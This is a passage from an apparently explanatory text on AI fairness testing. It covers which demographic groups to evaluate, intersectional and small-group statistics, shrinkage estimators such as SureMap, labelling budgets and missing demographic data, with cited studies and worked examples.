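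Legislators mostly chose groups with a long history of exclusion, so a place on a legal list of protected groups is good evidence of disadvantage. But anti-discrimination laws grew out of concern about employers and landlords who shut people out. A program can also fail groups that nobody has ever been prejudiced against, such as people who wear glasses, and groups too small or too recent to have had much influence on legislation.

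One country's list of legally protected groups doesn't cover everyone once a product is sold in several countries. A company that sells one CV screener in Mumbai, Paris and New York faces three lists, and only one of them names caste. Merging them would be a sensible start, but the company would then be testing some groups in places where the law doesn't require it.

A failure that affects an unlisted group sometimes shows up in the results for a listed one. If a face scanner makes more errors on dark skin, a comparison by race will pick up part of the problem. Other failures don't show up at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that an interview program wrongly rejects 40% of suitable applicants with a Glasgow accent and 10% of the others, and that 5% of the men and 5% of the women have that accent. The error rate is then 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5% for both sexes, so comparing men and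 women shows no difference. A comparison by race would also show little if nearly everyone with the accent were in the large white category.

There are good reasons to keep the groups named in law on every list. When every auditor in New York uses the same categories, outsiders can compare employers, and no employer can choose the groups that make its tool look good. People also disagree about which groups are marginalised, so a private list may reflect its author's politics. These concerns about guesswork are weaker reasons to exclude other groups, because a team can record why it added each one and the evidence behind it. For example, a team might add people with a Glasgow accent because its speech recogniser's training data contain almost none of them. Others can check that reason, and it doesn't depend on a political view.

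### Harm on top of injustice

Barocas and colleagues explain that many well-known evaluations focus on disadvantaged groups because a disparity may compound an existing injustice. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman developed this idea in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). One of her examples is an insurer that charges women more because their partners have beaten them. The insurer didn't cause the violence, and these women do face a higher risk. But it uses the effects of a wrong they have suffered as a reason to make them worse off again. Hellman argues that this gives the insurer a moral reason not to charge them more, although other reasons can outweigh it.

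Hellman's argument differs from Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, whatever the cause. If a government seized one group's land and a flood destroyed another's, leaving both equally poor, the Priority View would give both groups the same weight. On Hellman's view, a lender that rejects people for lack of property has an additional reason to worry about the group whose land was seized.

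One reply is that the cause of a disadvantage makes no difference to the person who needs the loan. A family ruined by a flood is as poor as a family ruined by theft, and it would be odd to put the flood victims second in line for testing because nobody is to blame for their loss. A team that follows Hellman must also judge historical wrongs, which it is badly placed to do. Defenders can answer that the worst injustices are well known, and that an organisation that profits from the effects of a wrong has a different relation to it than a bystander does. That seems a good reason to care about how a disparity arises, but it is less clear that the cause should decide which group comes first when both would suffer equally.

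The argument also covers fewer AI failures than the phrase "compounding injustice" suggests. It fits the system that enrolled patients in a care programme using past medical spending as a measure of need. Health services had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the earlier neglect became a reason for giving them less care. The argument doesn't fit a speech recogniser that mistranscribes African American English because its developers collected too few recordings. That system doesn't use the speakers' disadvantage as a reason for anything. The harm may still fall on people who have suffered injustice, and a team may want to give it extra weight, but it would then be relying on priority for people who are worse off, or on a broader idea of compounding than Hellman's.

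### Skin tone is not race

Once a team has chosen a group, it has to decide how to recognise the members. Barocas and colleagues distinguish social constructs, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Societies create social constructs and use them to treat people differently, and their boundaries vary by country and period. A camera can record observable properties directly.

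Researchers often use skin tone as a stand-in for race, but people of one race have a wide range of skin tones, and a Tamil person may have darker skin than many Black Americans. Race also affects things that a photo doesn't show, such as where someone went to school or what a recruiter assumes from their name. Gender Shades sorted its portraits by skin type, so its results apply to darker-skinned women and don't directly show how the programs treated Black women.

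The choice of groups can change what a test finds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office face scanner wrongly rejects 12% of darker-skinned employees and 2% of lighter-skinned ones. Three-quarters of the Black employees and a quarter of the Asian employees have darker skin. The error rate is then 9.5% for Black employees and 4.5% for Asian employees. An employer that compares only races may conclude that the scanner is a fairly small problem for its Asian staff, even though it rejects 12% of those with darker skin, the same rate as for darker-skinned Black employees.

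Skin tone is the better factor here for finding the cause, because it leads engineers to check the camera and the lighting. Barocas and colleagues note that poor light affects face detection more for darker skin than for lighter skin. Race is usually the better factor for legal and moral questions, because people have suffered discrimination based on it and the law names it. The same distinction applies to hairstyle and gender. If a program fails people with long hair, and most of them are women, Barocas and colleagues think it reasonable to say that the program performs worse for women, but an engineer who doesn't record hairstyle may never find out why.

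A team that chooses groups for legal reasons, or because the groups are disadvantaged, will normally need social categories, while a team that chooses them for technical reasons will need observable properties. It is best to record both where people agree to it.

Either kind of category can be hard to record. Official documents may give a gender that the person rejects. Asking people directly avoids that, but some would rather not answer, and a leaked list of employees' castes or religions could seriously harm them. Guessing race from photographs produces mistakes and can insult people by implying that everyone in a group looks the same. Observable properties avoid some of these problems but are hard to define precisely. The team has to decide how short "short hair" is, and why hair length matters if not for its connection with gender.

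Barocas and colleagues add that members of a group may not want an evaluation, whatever its benefits. A strong reason to test a system's fairness to a group doesn't give the organisation permission to collect data about that group.

### The groups that researchers study

Published research covers some groups far better than others. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from about ten years of research:

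| Factor | Papers | Share of the 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers cover several factors, but 58 papers covered only gender. Of the 151 that covered gender, 138 considered only men and women. A few papers covered caste, people who stutter, teenagers, or speakers of lesser-known Arabic and German dialects.

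Researchers most often said they chose gender for convenience, because large datasets with gender labels already exist. The product teams in the workshops also chose groups partly for convenience. Some researchers treated gender as a test case and expected their methods to work for other factors. Ghosh and Wilson object that a system can become fairer to women without benefiting caste-oppressed groups or people who stutter.

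The percentages are only a rough guide to the whole field. Ghosh and Wilson searched four computing conferences and publishers, and screened only the first 250 search results for two of them. Their review does not cover medical journals, which may well pay more attention to age and disability. But gender's lead over everything else is so large that a broader search would probably not remove it.

The imbalance can mislead a team that estimates the chance of a disparity from published results. The team will find dozens of papers on gender and perhaps two on caste, and may conclude that a caste disparity is unlikely, when the lack of studies means that the chance is unknown.

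### Do models do worse on neglected groups?

In *Breaking the Benchmark*, Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are more biased about groups that researchers neglect. They used only those questions from BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias, that can't be answered from the accompanying story. For example, the story might say that an old man and a young man applied for a job, and the question might be which of them was bad with computers. A careful model should reply that it can't tell. The researchers counted how often eight models named someone anyway.

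The researchers sorted eight factors into a well-studied set (gender, race, religion and nationality) and a less-studied set (age, disability, physical appearance and socio-economic status), and drew about 1,200 questions for each. Because models may have memorised BBQ, they had another model reword the questions and rewrite each story into longer versions with different people. Three other models checked that the new stories still left the question open.

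| Factor | Named someone, original BBQ | Named someone, story and question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21.7% | 56.0% |
| Nationality | 22.7% | 51.7% |
| Race | 24.9% | 51.7% |
| Religion | 26.0% | 56.7% |
| Age | 36.1% | 63.7% |
| Disability | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Physical appearance | 24.3% | 56.5% |
| Socio-economic status | 28.2% | 59.3% |

On the original questions, the models named someone 23.8% of the time for the well-studied factors and 29.6% for the less-studied ones. On the rewritten questions, the figures were 54.0% and 60.8%. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues report that models did up to 14% worse on less-studied groups. That figure seems to be the 14.4 percentage point gap between age and gender on the original questions, which is the largest in the table and about twice the typical gap.

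The clearest finding is that rewriting roughly doubled the rate for every factor. A model that looks cautious on a well-known test may just have learned that test. This matters to any team that relies on a supplier's benchmark scores, whichever groups it cares about.

The evidence that neglect matters is much weaker. Much of the difference between the well-studied and less-studied factors comes from age, which was counted as less-studied even though Ghosh and Wilson found more papers on it than on religion or nationality. Moving age to the well-studied set shrinks the gap from 5.8 points to 1.2 on the original questions, and from 6.8 to 3.9 after rewriting. On the original questions, the models also did slightly better on physical appearance, a supposedly neglected factor, than on race and religion. Two of the eight models, Mistral and Gemma 3, named someone less often for the less-studied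 factors than for the well-studied ones on those questions, but all eight named someone more often for the less-studied factors after the rewriting.

Another problem is that the measure counts any definite answer as biased, so a model that picks the young man as the one who was bad with computers scores the same as one that picks the old man. Some of the rewritten stories may also have contained an answer after all. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with the model judges less often on the less-studied factors (84% and 71%) than on the well-studied ones (89% and 79%). If more of the stories about less-studied factors could be answered, models would name someone more often on them without being more biased.

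As with the stereotypes in *Redirected, Not Removed*, even a reliable gap would not show that neglect was the cause. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues offer neglect only as "one possible explanation", because developers have concentrated on reducing bias about gender and race. Another is that the models have learned real averages. Older people use computers less on average, and a model that has learned this may be more likely to guess on questions about age than on questions about religion.

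Results on a different test also suggest that neglect is not the whole cause. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) ran four small models on StereoSet, which measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. They found less bias about race and religion than about gender, even though gender is the most studied factor. Gender bias may have started higher and fallen because of researchers' attention, but neither study followed models over time, so neither can show whether this happened.

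Teams that buy a model often look first at its system card, the report a developer publishes with it. In 2025, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 both included BBQ results. BBQ covers nine factors, including age, disability and sexual orientation, but not caste or accent. The cards' main BBQ scores combined all nine, so a buyer could not see whether the model did better on gender than on age. A buyer with older customers would have to ask the developer for the separate scores or run the age questions itself.

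## How finely to divide groups, and what the data can show

A team that scores each factor separately still has to decide how finely to divide it. A buyer who asks a developer for results by race may get a single figure for Asian people, a group that includes Koreans, Indians and many others. Finer groups can reveal failures that a broad one hides, but each contains fewer people, so its results are less certain.

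### What coarse groups hide

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe an extreme case. A program approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equal in size, it has these approval rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
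| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A program can reject every Black woman and every white man even though comparing its results by race alone, or by sex alone, shows no difference. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and point out that it can happen by accident.

Combining factors can still miss disparities if one of the factors is too coarse. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves as "Asian" or more specifically as, say, Chinese. It compared how well five risk scores predicted outcomes such as admission to hospital across four broad racial groups and 26 finer ones. For several outcomes and measures, performance varied more among the five Asian groups than among the four broad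 groups. By one measure, the scores also worked worse for Brazilian patients than for white patients as a whole on all three outcomes studied.

Some of this variation may reflect how ill the patients were. In predicting admissions, false positive and false negative rates varied significantly within all four broad groups, but the scores' ability to rank patients by risk varied significantly only among Black patients. A group that arrives sicker can have a different false positive rate even if the score ranks its members just as well. The data also come from a single hospital, where only about 20% of patients described themselves more specifically. Still, a tester who saw only the four broad groups would have missed most of these differences. The gaps can be even larger between groups that software finds automatically, according to *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in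 Clinical AI* (2026).

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, looked at how finely to divide Asian and Pacific Islander people. This broad category dates from the late 1960s, when American campaigners wanted to unite separate communities for political purposes. Wang and colleagues used 2018 census data from California for two tasks: predicting people's incomes and predicting whether their journey to work took more than 20 minutes. They trained an ordinary neural network and five methods designed to improve fairness. Each learned from the same people with three sets of labels, which treated Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups, or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian.

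Wang and colleagues tested each program on the finest groups, whichever labels it had learned from. For each group, they averaged the program's scores for the people who had the outcome, then measured the largest gap between any two groups' averages. Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest gap. On the travel task, a method based on Kearns and colleagues' work gave the smallest gap, 3 percentage points, when it used only two groups. With many small groups, a program may learn the quirks of a few people or miss patterns that the groups share.

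Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to try several levels of detail in training, but advise testers to generally use the finest groups they know of, show how uncertain the results are, and report results for the larger group as well. Their experiment doesn't show how much a coarse test would have missed, because every test used fine groups. The evidence for that comes from Movva and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also left out groups with fewer than 300 people, which are the hardest to test.

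Groups can be divided too finely. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect program is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misclassifies. That group has an error rate of 100% by definition, so the team learns nothing from finding it. A failing group is informative if the team can describe its members without looking at the program's mistakes, and if the program also fails people who fit that description in new data.

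### How weighting discounts small groups

Kearns and colleagues score a violation by multiplying a group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. A program passes if no group's score exceeds a chosen limit.

A program can easily pass this test even if it treats a small group unfairly. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percentage points. If a group makes up 40% of applicants and its approval rate is 2 points below average, it scores 0.8 and the program fails. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and its approval rate is 40 points below average, it scores 0.4 and the program passes. The program can even reject every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants or less and still pass.

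Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that this weighting may leave small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. Wang and colleagues add that underrepresented groups should arguably be the focus of intersectional fairness. Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for the weighting, since a handful of people is too few to estimate a rate precisely. But that is a reason to report a small group's result as uncertain, and the weighting applies even when the team has plenty of data on the group. The weighting also favors large groups, as any ranking by total harm does, and few readers will notice because it is built into the pass mark.

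Kearns and colleagues' own experiment shows that the same violation score can represent very different gaps between groups. They trained programs to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, while limiting differences in false positives between groups defined by 18 mostly racial attributes. Error rates ranged from about 21% with no violation to about 12% with a violation score of 0.025. That score could mean a 10-point gap affecting low-crime communities that make up 25% of the total, or a 50-point gap affecting 5%. A team can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the size of the group and the size of the gap separately.

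### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of the people in a group. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), where n is the number of people tested. With 30 people the margin is about 11 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 2. An 11-point margin around 10% includes negative error rates, which are impossible, so small groups need more careful formulas. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing medical models by group, switches to a different method for one common measure when a group has 50 people or fewer.

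A comparison needs more people, because the figures for both groups are uncertain. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real disparity (80% power). It uses the usual 5% significance level, meaning that when there is no disparity, the test will still report one 5% of the time.

| True error rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
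| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

The earlier count of possible tests was based on 200 examples per result. A test of that size would usually detect a 10-point disparity but would miss a 5-point disparity about two-thirds of the time.

Some measures need many more people. A false negative rate counts only those who should have had a positive result. If 10% of patients need a care programme, a team has to test about 6,800 patients in each group to find 680 who need it.

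Groups in real datasets quickly become small as they are divided more finely. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Of the women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, gender and age gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people.

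Testers often leave small groups out or merge them into "other". *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) used hospital records with 8 answers for race and 48 for ethnicity, but the sample was too small to use that detail. Merging can also hide a group that has a clear identity. Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 US census in which 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic. Reporting a small group's results with a wide margin of error at least shows readers that how well the system serves that group is uncertain.

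A test that finds no significant disparity in a small group is weak evidence that none exists. Even if the system makes no mistakes on 30 people, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%.

The team can draw clearer conclusions if it sets a tolerance, the largest disparity it will accept. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) calculates a lower bound, roughly the smallest disparity that fits the data. With a tolerance of 5 points, a lower bound of 6 is enough to certify a violation. A lower bound of 2 shows that there is a disparity but not that it exceeds the tolerance, and a lower bound of zero doesn't show that there is any disparity. To show that the disparity is within the tolerance, the team would need an upper bound below 5 points, which a small sample will rarely give.

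The closer the true disparity is to the tolerance, the more data it takes to tell them apart. In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the amount needed rises with the inverse square of the distance between the disparity and the tolerance. Telling a 6-point disparity from a 5-point tolerance therefore takes about 16 times as much data as telling a 9-point disparity from it. The study covered the rules that hospitals and call centres use to serve people, not AI models, but the statistics are the same.

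### Testing many groups at once

A team that tests 40 groups at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if the system treats all of them equally. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 groups, each result has to meet a level of 0.125% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But it makes real disparities harder to detect. With 680 people in each group, the chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15% falls from 80% to about 33%. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 1,440 people in each group.

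The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the test flags, so a few are acceptable if most of the flagged disparities are real. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no disparity.
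2. Put the p-values in order from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 5% × 1/40, the next with 5% × 2/40, and so on.
4. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that group and all those before it.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02, and the other 35 are above 0.05. Without correction, the team would flag all five groups. Bonferroni flags only the first, because its limit is 0.00125 for every group. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.005 but the fifth is above its limit of 0.00625.

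Groups that overlap, such as women and women over 65, complicate the mathematics because their results are related. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that the procedure still works for overlapping groups if there is enough data and the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether the system made a mistake.

How strict a test should be depends on how the team will use the result. Tang and colleagues distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, from screening, where missing a disparity is worse than an extra warning. This is much the same as the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory evaluations, and a team can screen first and then certify. If 4 of the 40 groups have a real 5-point disparity, an uncorrected screen with 680 people in each group would flag about five groups on average, roughly three of them correctly. The team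 could then retest those five with fresh data. The Bonferroni correction would divide the significance threshold by 5 instead of 40, so the second test would need about 1,000 people in each group instead of 1,440. However, a real disparity has to be detected twice, and with an 80% chance each time, the chance of detecting it in both tests is only 64%.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

When a group is too small to test alone, statisticians can use what they know about similar groups. This is called borrowing strength.

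A team can estimate each group's error rate separately, using only that group's data. These estimates are right on average, but in small groups they vary widely by chance. If 40 groups of 30 people all had a true error rate of 10%, about three would still show 20% or more. The team can instead pool everyone and use the overall rate for every group. That estimate is more stable, but by using it the team assumes that the groups have the same error rate, so it can't find the disparities it is looking for.

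A weighted compromise uses both. The team starts with an estimate of the rate in similar groups, called the prior mean, and of how much those groups typically differ from it, called the prior spread. It then works out how much weight to give the group's own result:

weight = prior spread² / (prior spread² + sampling spread²)

The sampling spread is how much the group's result would typically vary by chance. For example, take a prior mean of 10%, a prior spread of 3 points and a system that fails 6 of the 30 people tested, or 20%. At an error rate of 10%, the sampling spread for 30 people is about 5.5 points. The weight is 9 / (9 + 30), or 23%, so the estimate is 0.23 × 20% + 0.77 × 10% = 12.3%. The weight rises as the group's own data increase:

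| People tested, with 20% errors | Weight on the group's own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23% | 12.3% |
| 300 | 75% | 17.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 19.1% |

Statisticians call this shrinkage because the estimates move towards the prior mean. Medical researchers use it to estimate how well a treatment works for different kinds of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical clinical trials that shrinkage can predict results better than standard methods.

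### How SureMap estimates small groups

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) applies shrinkage to intersectional groups. For example, it treats the error rate for women over 65 as the sum of an effect shared by all groups, an effect of being a woman, an effect of being over 65, and an effect of that combination. Data on older men help to estimate the rate for older women because both groups share the effect of age.

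Each of these effects has its own prior spread. SureMap sets the spreads using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for estimating how inaccurate the final figures will be when the true rates are unknown. If sex seems to make little difference in the data, SureMap gives its effect a small spread. Herlihy and colleagues' earlier method, structured regression, uses a similar idea, and two researchers worked on both papers.

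SureMap can also use results from other customers of the same model. A hospital that has tested the model on only a few Korean patients can take other hospitals' results for Korean patients as its starting point. The hospitals need to share only each group's average result, its size, and a measure of how much individual results vary, so patient records can stay at each hospital.

To measure accuracy, Khodak and colleagues treated each group's result in a full dataset as the truth, drew smaller samples from that dataset, and checked how close each method came. The last two tests in the table used results from several simulated customers:

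| Data | Model tested | Result for SureMap |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients' records | A simple program predicting where patients go after hospital | More accurate than all the rival methods, especially for small groups |
| US census records | The language model Llama 3 70B, predicting income | The same |
| Voice recordings | A small version of the speech recogniser Whisper | About level with an older shrinkage method |
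| Census data from 50 US states and territories | A program trained on Californians to predict income | Typically half the average error of separate estimates; better in 48 of the 50 |
| Voice recordings in 20 clusters | The same small version of Whisper | Average error 2 to 3.5 times smaller than that of separate estimates in every cluster |

The figures for the states come from samples of 10% of the data. SureMap also improved on the single-customer methods when it had results from just one other customer.

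These gains are large, but the "customers" were states or clusters of recordings, not real companies. In most of the voice tests, Khodak and colleagues reassigned about half the recordings at random, which made the clusters more alike. SureMap still did best when they varied the share they reassigned. They also left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full dataset, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works for the very smallest groups.

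An organisation with twelve products built on one model could treat its products as twelve customers. This would help most if the model had the same weaknesses in every product. If a group's results depended mainly on the product, as toxicity depended on the prompts in Bouchard's tests, the organisation could learn little about the group's results in one product from the others.

Later work has applied shrinkage to other aspects of fairness. For instance, *MESD* (2026) uses it to compare how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across small intersectional groups.

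### When smoothing hides a real disparity

The 12.3% estimate is sensible if the group's 20% error rate was due to chance. But if the true rate is 20%, estimates from samples of 30 people will average 12.3%, and a 10-point disparity will look like 2.3 points.

Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates tend to understate disparity, which could make a system look fairer than it is, so they advise testers to look at confidence intervals too. In the example, however, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 17%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. The interval relies on the same assumption that similar groups rarely differ from the mean by much more than 3 points. If that assumption is wrong for this group, a narrow interval is misleading.

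A method can therefore be more accurate on average and still give a worse estimate for the group that matters most. Suppose there are ten groups of 30 people, nine with a true error rate of 10% and one with 20%. Shrinkage reduces the typical error of the estimate for each of the nine from 5.5 percentage points to 1.3. For the tenth group, the typical error rises slightly, from 7.3 points to 7.9, and the estimate is now nearly always too low, which makes the system look better than it is.

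The extreme case of gerrymandering is especially hard for these methods because race alone and gender alone have no effect on the approval rate. Only the effect of the combination shows that the program rejects every Black woman. Khodak and colleagues found that most of SureMap's benefit came from the shared and single-factor effects. With little data on Black women, a method that relies on those effects would pull its estimate of their approval rate towards 50%.

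*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on school assessments, similarly found that heavy borrowing increased the error for extremely small groups when the borrowed data came from people unlike those in the group.

A team can reasonably use the compromise estimate to decide which groups to test further, but not to declare a small group well served. It can report the separate estimate alongside, with the number of people tested. When the two estimates differ widely, as 20% and 12.3% do, the team should collect more data. If it tests 300 people and still finds a rate of 20%, the compromise estimate rises to 17.5%, and the choice of prior matters much less.

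### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Labelling a case means establishing the right answer, often by paying an expert, to check the system's answer against. A team that can afford only 1,000 labels can still choose whose cases to label. Say one group makes up 90% of users, another makes up 10%, and both have error rates near 10%. A random sample would contain about 900 people from the first group and 100 from the second, giving a margin of error of 6.2 points on the difference between their error rates. Taking 500 from each reduces the margin to 3.7 points. A random sample would need about 2,800 people to reach the same margin. To estimate the system's overall error rate from the evenly split sample, the team must weight each group by its true share of users.

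The team can also choose which cases within each group experts should label. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes a method that starts with a model's predicted label for every case and an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. OPAL uses the uncertainty to set each case's chance of going to an expert, so that the final comparison between groups is as precise as the budget allows. It then uses the experts' labels to correct the predictions. If a case had a one-in-four chance of selection, its correction counts four times, to account for similar cases that no expert labeled.

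Ma and Candès tried this on chest X-rays, comparing how common an enlarged heart was among patients above and below the age of 40. Their estimate was about as precise as one from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. They studied a disease, but the same method could compare a model's error rates, since a mistake is also a yes-or-no label. If the guesses are poor for a neglected group, the corrections still prevent a systematic error, but the team saves few labels.

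When a team is testing several groups, labelling more cases for a group whose result is already clear is wasteful. Liu and colleagues' method directs more of the sample to comparisons close to the tolerance. A team using it could stop early on a group with a 20-point disparity and use the remaining labels on one whose disparity might be 3 points or 8. The team should set a maximum number of labels for each group, because testing a disparity almost exactly at the tolerance could use up all the labels without giving an answer.

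Working in batches makes this easier. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose each batch by predicting which labels will most reduce uncertainty about a model's performance. Planning just one batch ahead beat common rules of thumb. The method is meant for cases where existing labels cover the wrong people, such as a hospital that has diagnoses only for patients whom doctors decided to screen. It isn't specific to demographic groups, but the same gap can affect a group whose members rarely saw a doctor. A team that works in batches also has to plan when to stop. If it tests at the 5% significance level after every batch and stops at the first positive result, it will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

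When a supplier owns the system, a team may only be able to send it cases and see the decisions. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose ALeBi, a method that chooses which cases to send. It estimates the largest difference in favourable decisions between any two groups without reconstructing the supplier's model. One version still works if the supplier falsifies some answers to hide unfairness, as long as each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false. ALeBi needs no expert labels because it compares decisions rather than mistakes, but this also means it can't show whether the system is less accurate for one group.

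### When demographic data are missing

All of these methods require the team to know who belongs to which group, and many teams lack that information. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on that list, so a team can test for them under the law's ordinary rules.

The EU's AI Act makes an exception when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended this exception beyond high-risk systems. The original conditions, for high-risk systems, require the provider to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must also limit who can see the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

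A team that can't get people's own answers may guess instead, for example by inferring ethnicity from surnames. Guessing doesn't avoid the legal rules on special-category data, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation fall into that category. Guesses can also make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose an AI system's true error rate is 10% for the majority and 20% for a minority, and a program guesses each person's group from their surname. Of the people the program labels as minority, 70% belong to the minority, as do 5% of those it labels as majority. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's, the measured error rates are 17% for the minority and 10.5% for the majority, so the measured disparity is 6.5 percentage points instead of 10.

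But the two kinds of mistake may well be related. Suppose a CV screener penalises some applicants because of their surnames. It wrongly rejects 30% of suitable minority applicants with recognisable surnames, but only 10% of those without them, the same rate as for the majority. If half of the suitable minority applicants have recognisable surnames, the overall rate for the minority is 20%. The surname program identifies only that half, so it shows a disparity of 20 points instead of 10. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) covers ways to improve estimates of disparities when group membership is uncertain, but any correction depends on knowing how the guesses are wrong.

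Dividing people into finer groups makes their privacy harder to protect. If a hospital publishes that its system failed all six Hispanic women over 80, anyone who knows one of them learns that it failed her. The hospital could share such results only with the people who need them to fix the system, and publish results for a broader group with a note that finer results exist.

Asking paid volunteers to describe themselves is usually the safest alternative to guessing. To compare two groups with error rates of 10% and 15%, a team needs about 680 volunteers from each, which is expensive but possible for a few groups. Volunteers may differ from other users because people who distrust the organisation are less likely to come forward. The team can partly check for this without more demographic data by comparing the system's overall error rate for volunteers with its rate for a random sample of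 other users.

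## Choosing what to test when nobody knows where the failures are

A team that recruits volunteers from two groups has already decided which groups to compare, often with little evidence. When a team says it doesn't know where a system fails, it may be uncertain about any of four things. This section uses a meeting summariser as the example.

| What the team doesn't know | Example | What would help |
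|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Nobody on the team has thought of people who stutter | Asking users and experts, or searching the results for groups that do badly |
| Whether a disparity exists | The summariser may leave out more of what they say | A test |
| How bad it is | A lost remark may be a nuisance, or may cost someone the credit for an idea | A test to measure the gap, and people who stutter to describe its effects |
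| Which values should decide | A few serious harms may or may not outweigh many small ones | A discussion and a decision |

More data can usually settle whether a disparity exists and how large it is. But it can help identify who is affected only if it records the relevant characteristic. If no field in the meeting logs shows who stutters, logs from more meetings won't reveal the problem. More data also can't settle a disagreement about values, although it sometimes makes the disagreement irrelevant, as with the benefits checker.

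Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) found in *EARN Fairness* that giving people information did little to remove such disagreements. They explained eight fairness measures to 18 people with no AI background, using a credit-rating model as the example. Seven people's first choice was a measure that compares groups only among applicants who are alike in relevant ways, such as employment or savings. Six chose one that checks whether an applicant's result would change if only a characteristic such as sex or age were different. The largest acceptable gap between groups ranged from zero to 30 percentage points, depending on the person.

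The participants then met in three teams to agree on a measure. In one team, everyone explained and demonstrated their choices, but nobody changed their mind. Another team split three against three, then settled on one measure for general use and a second for people who complain. The study was small and covered a single scenario, but it suggests that an organisation needs a way to compromise on values as well as a way to collect evidence.

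### What a test is worth

A test helps a team choose what to do only if the result could change its decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fix costs 30 and an unfixed disparity does harm equal to 100 in the same unit. The fix always works, but the 30 is wasted if there was no disparity. Three groups have 95%, 40% and 10% chances of a disparity.

Without a test, the team can fix the problem for 30 or leave it and expect a cost of 100 × the chance of a disparity. With a perfect test, it pays for the fix only when there is something to fix, so it expects to pay 30 × the chance. The value of the test is the difference between the two:

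value of a perfect test = (the smaller of 30 and 100 × chance) − 30 × chance

| Chance of a disparity | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Fix it | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | Fix it | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 10% | Leave it | 10 | 3 | 7 |

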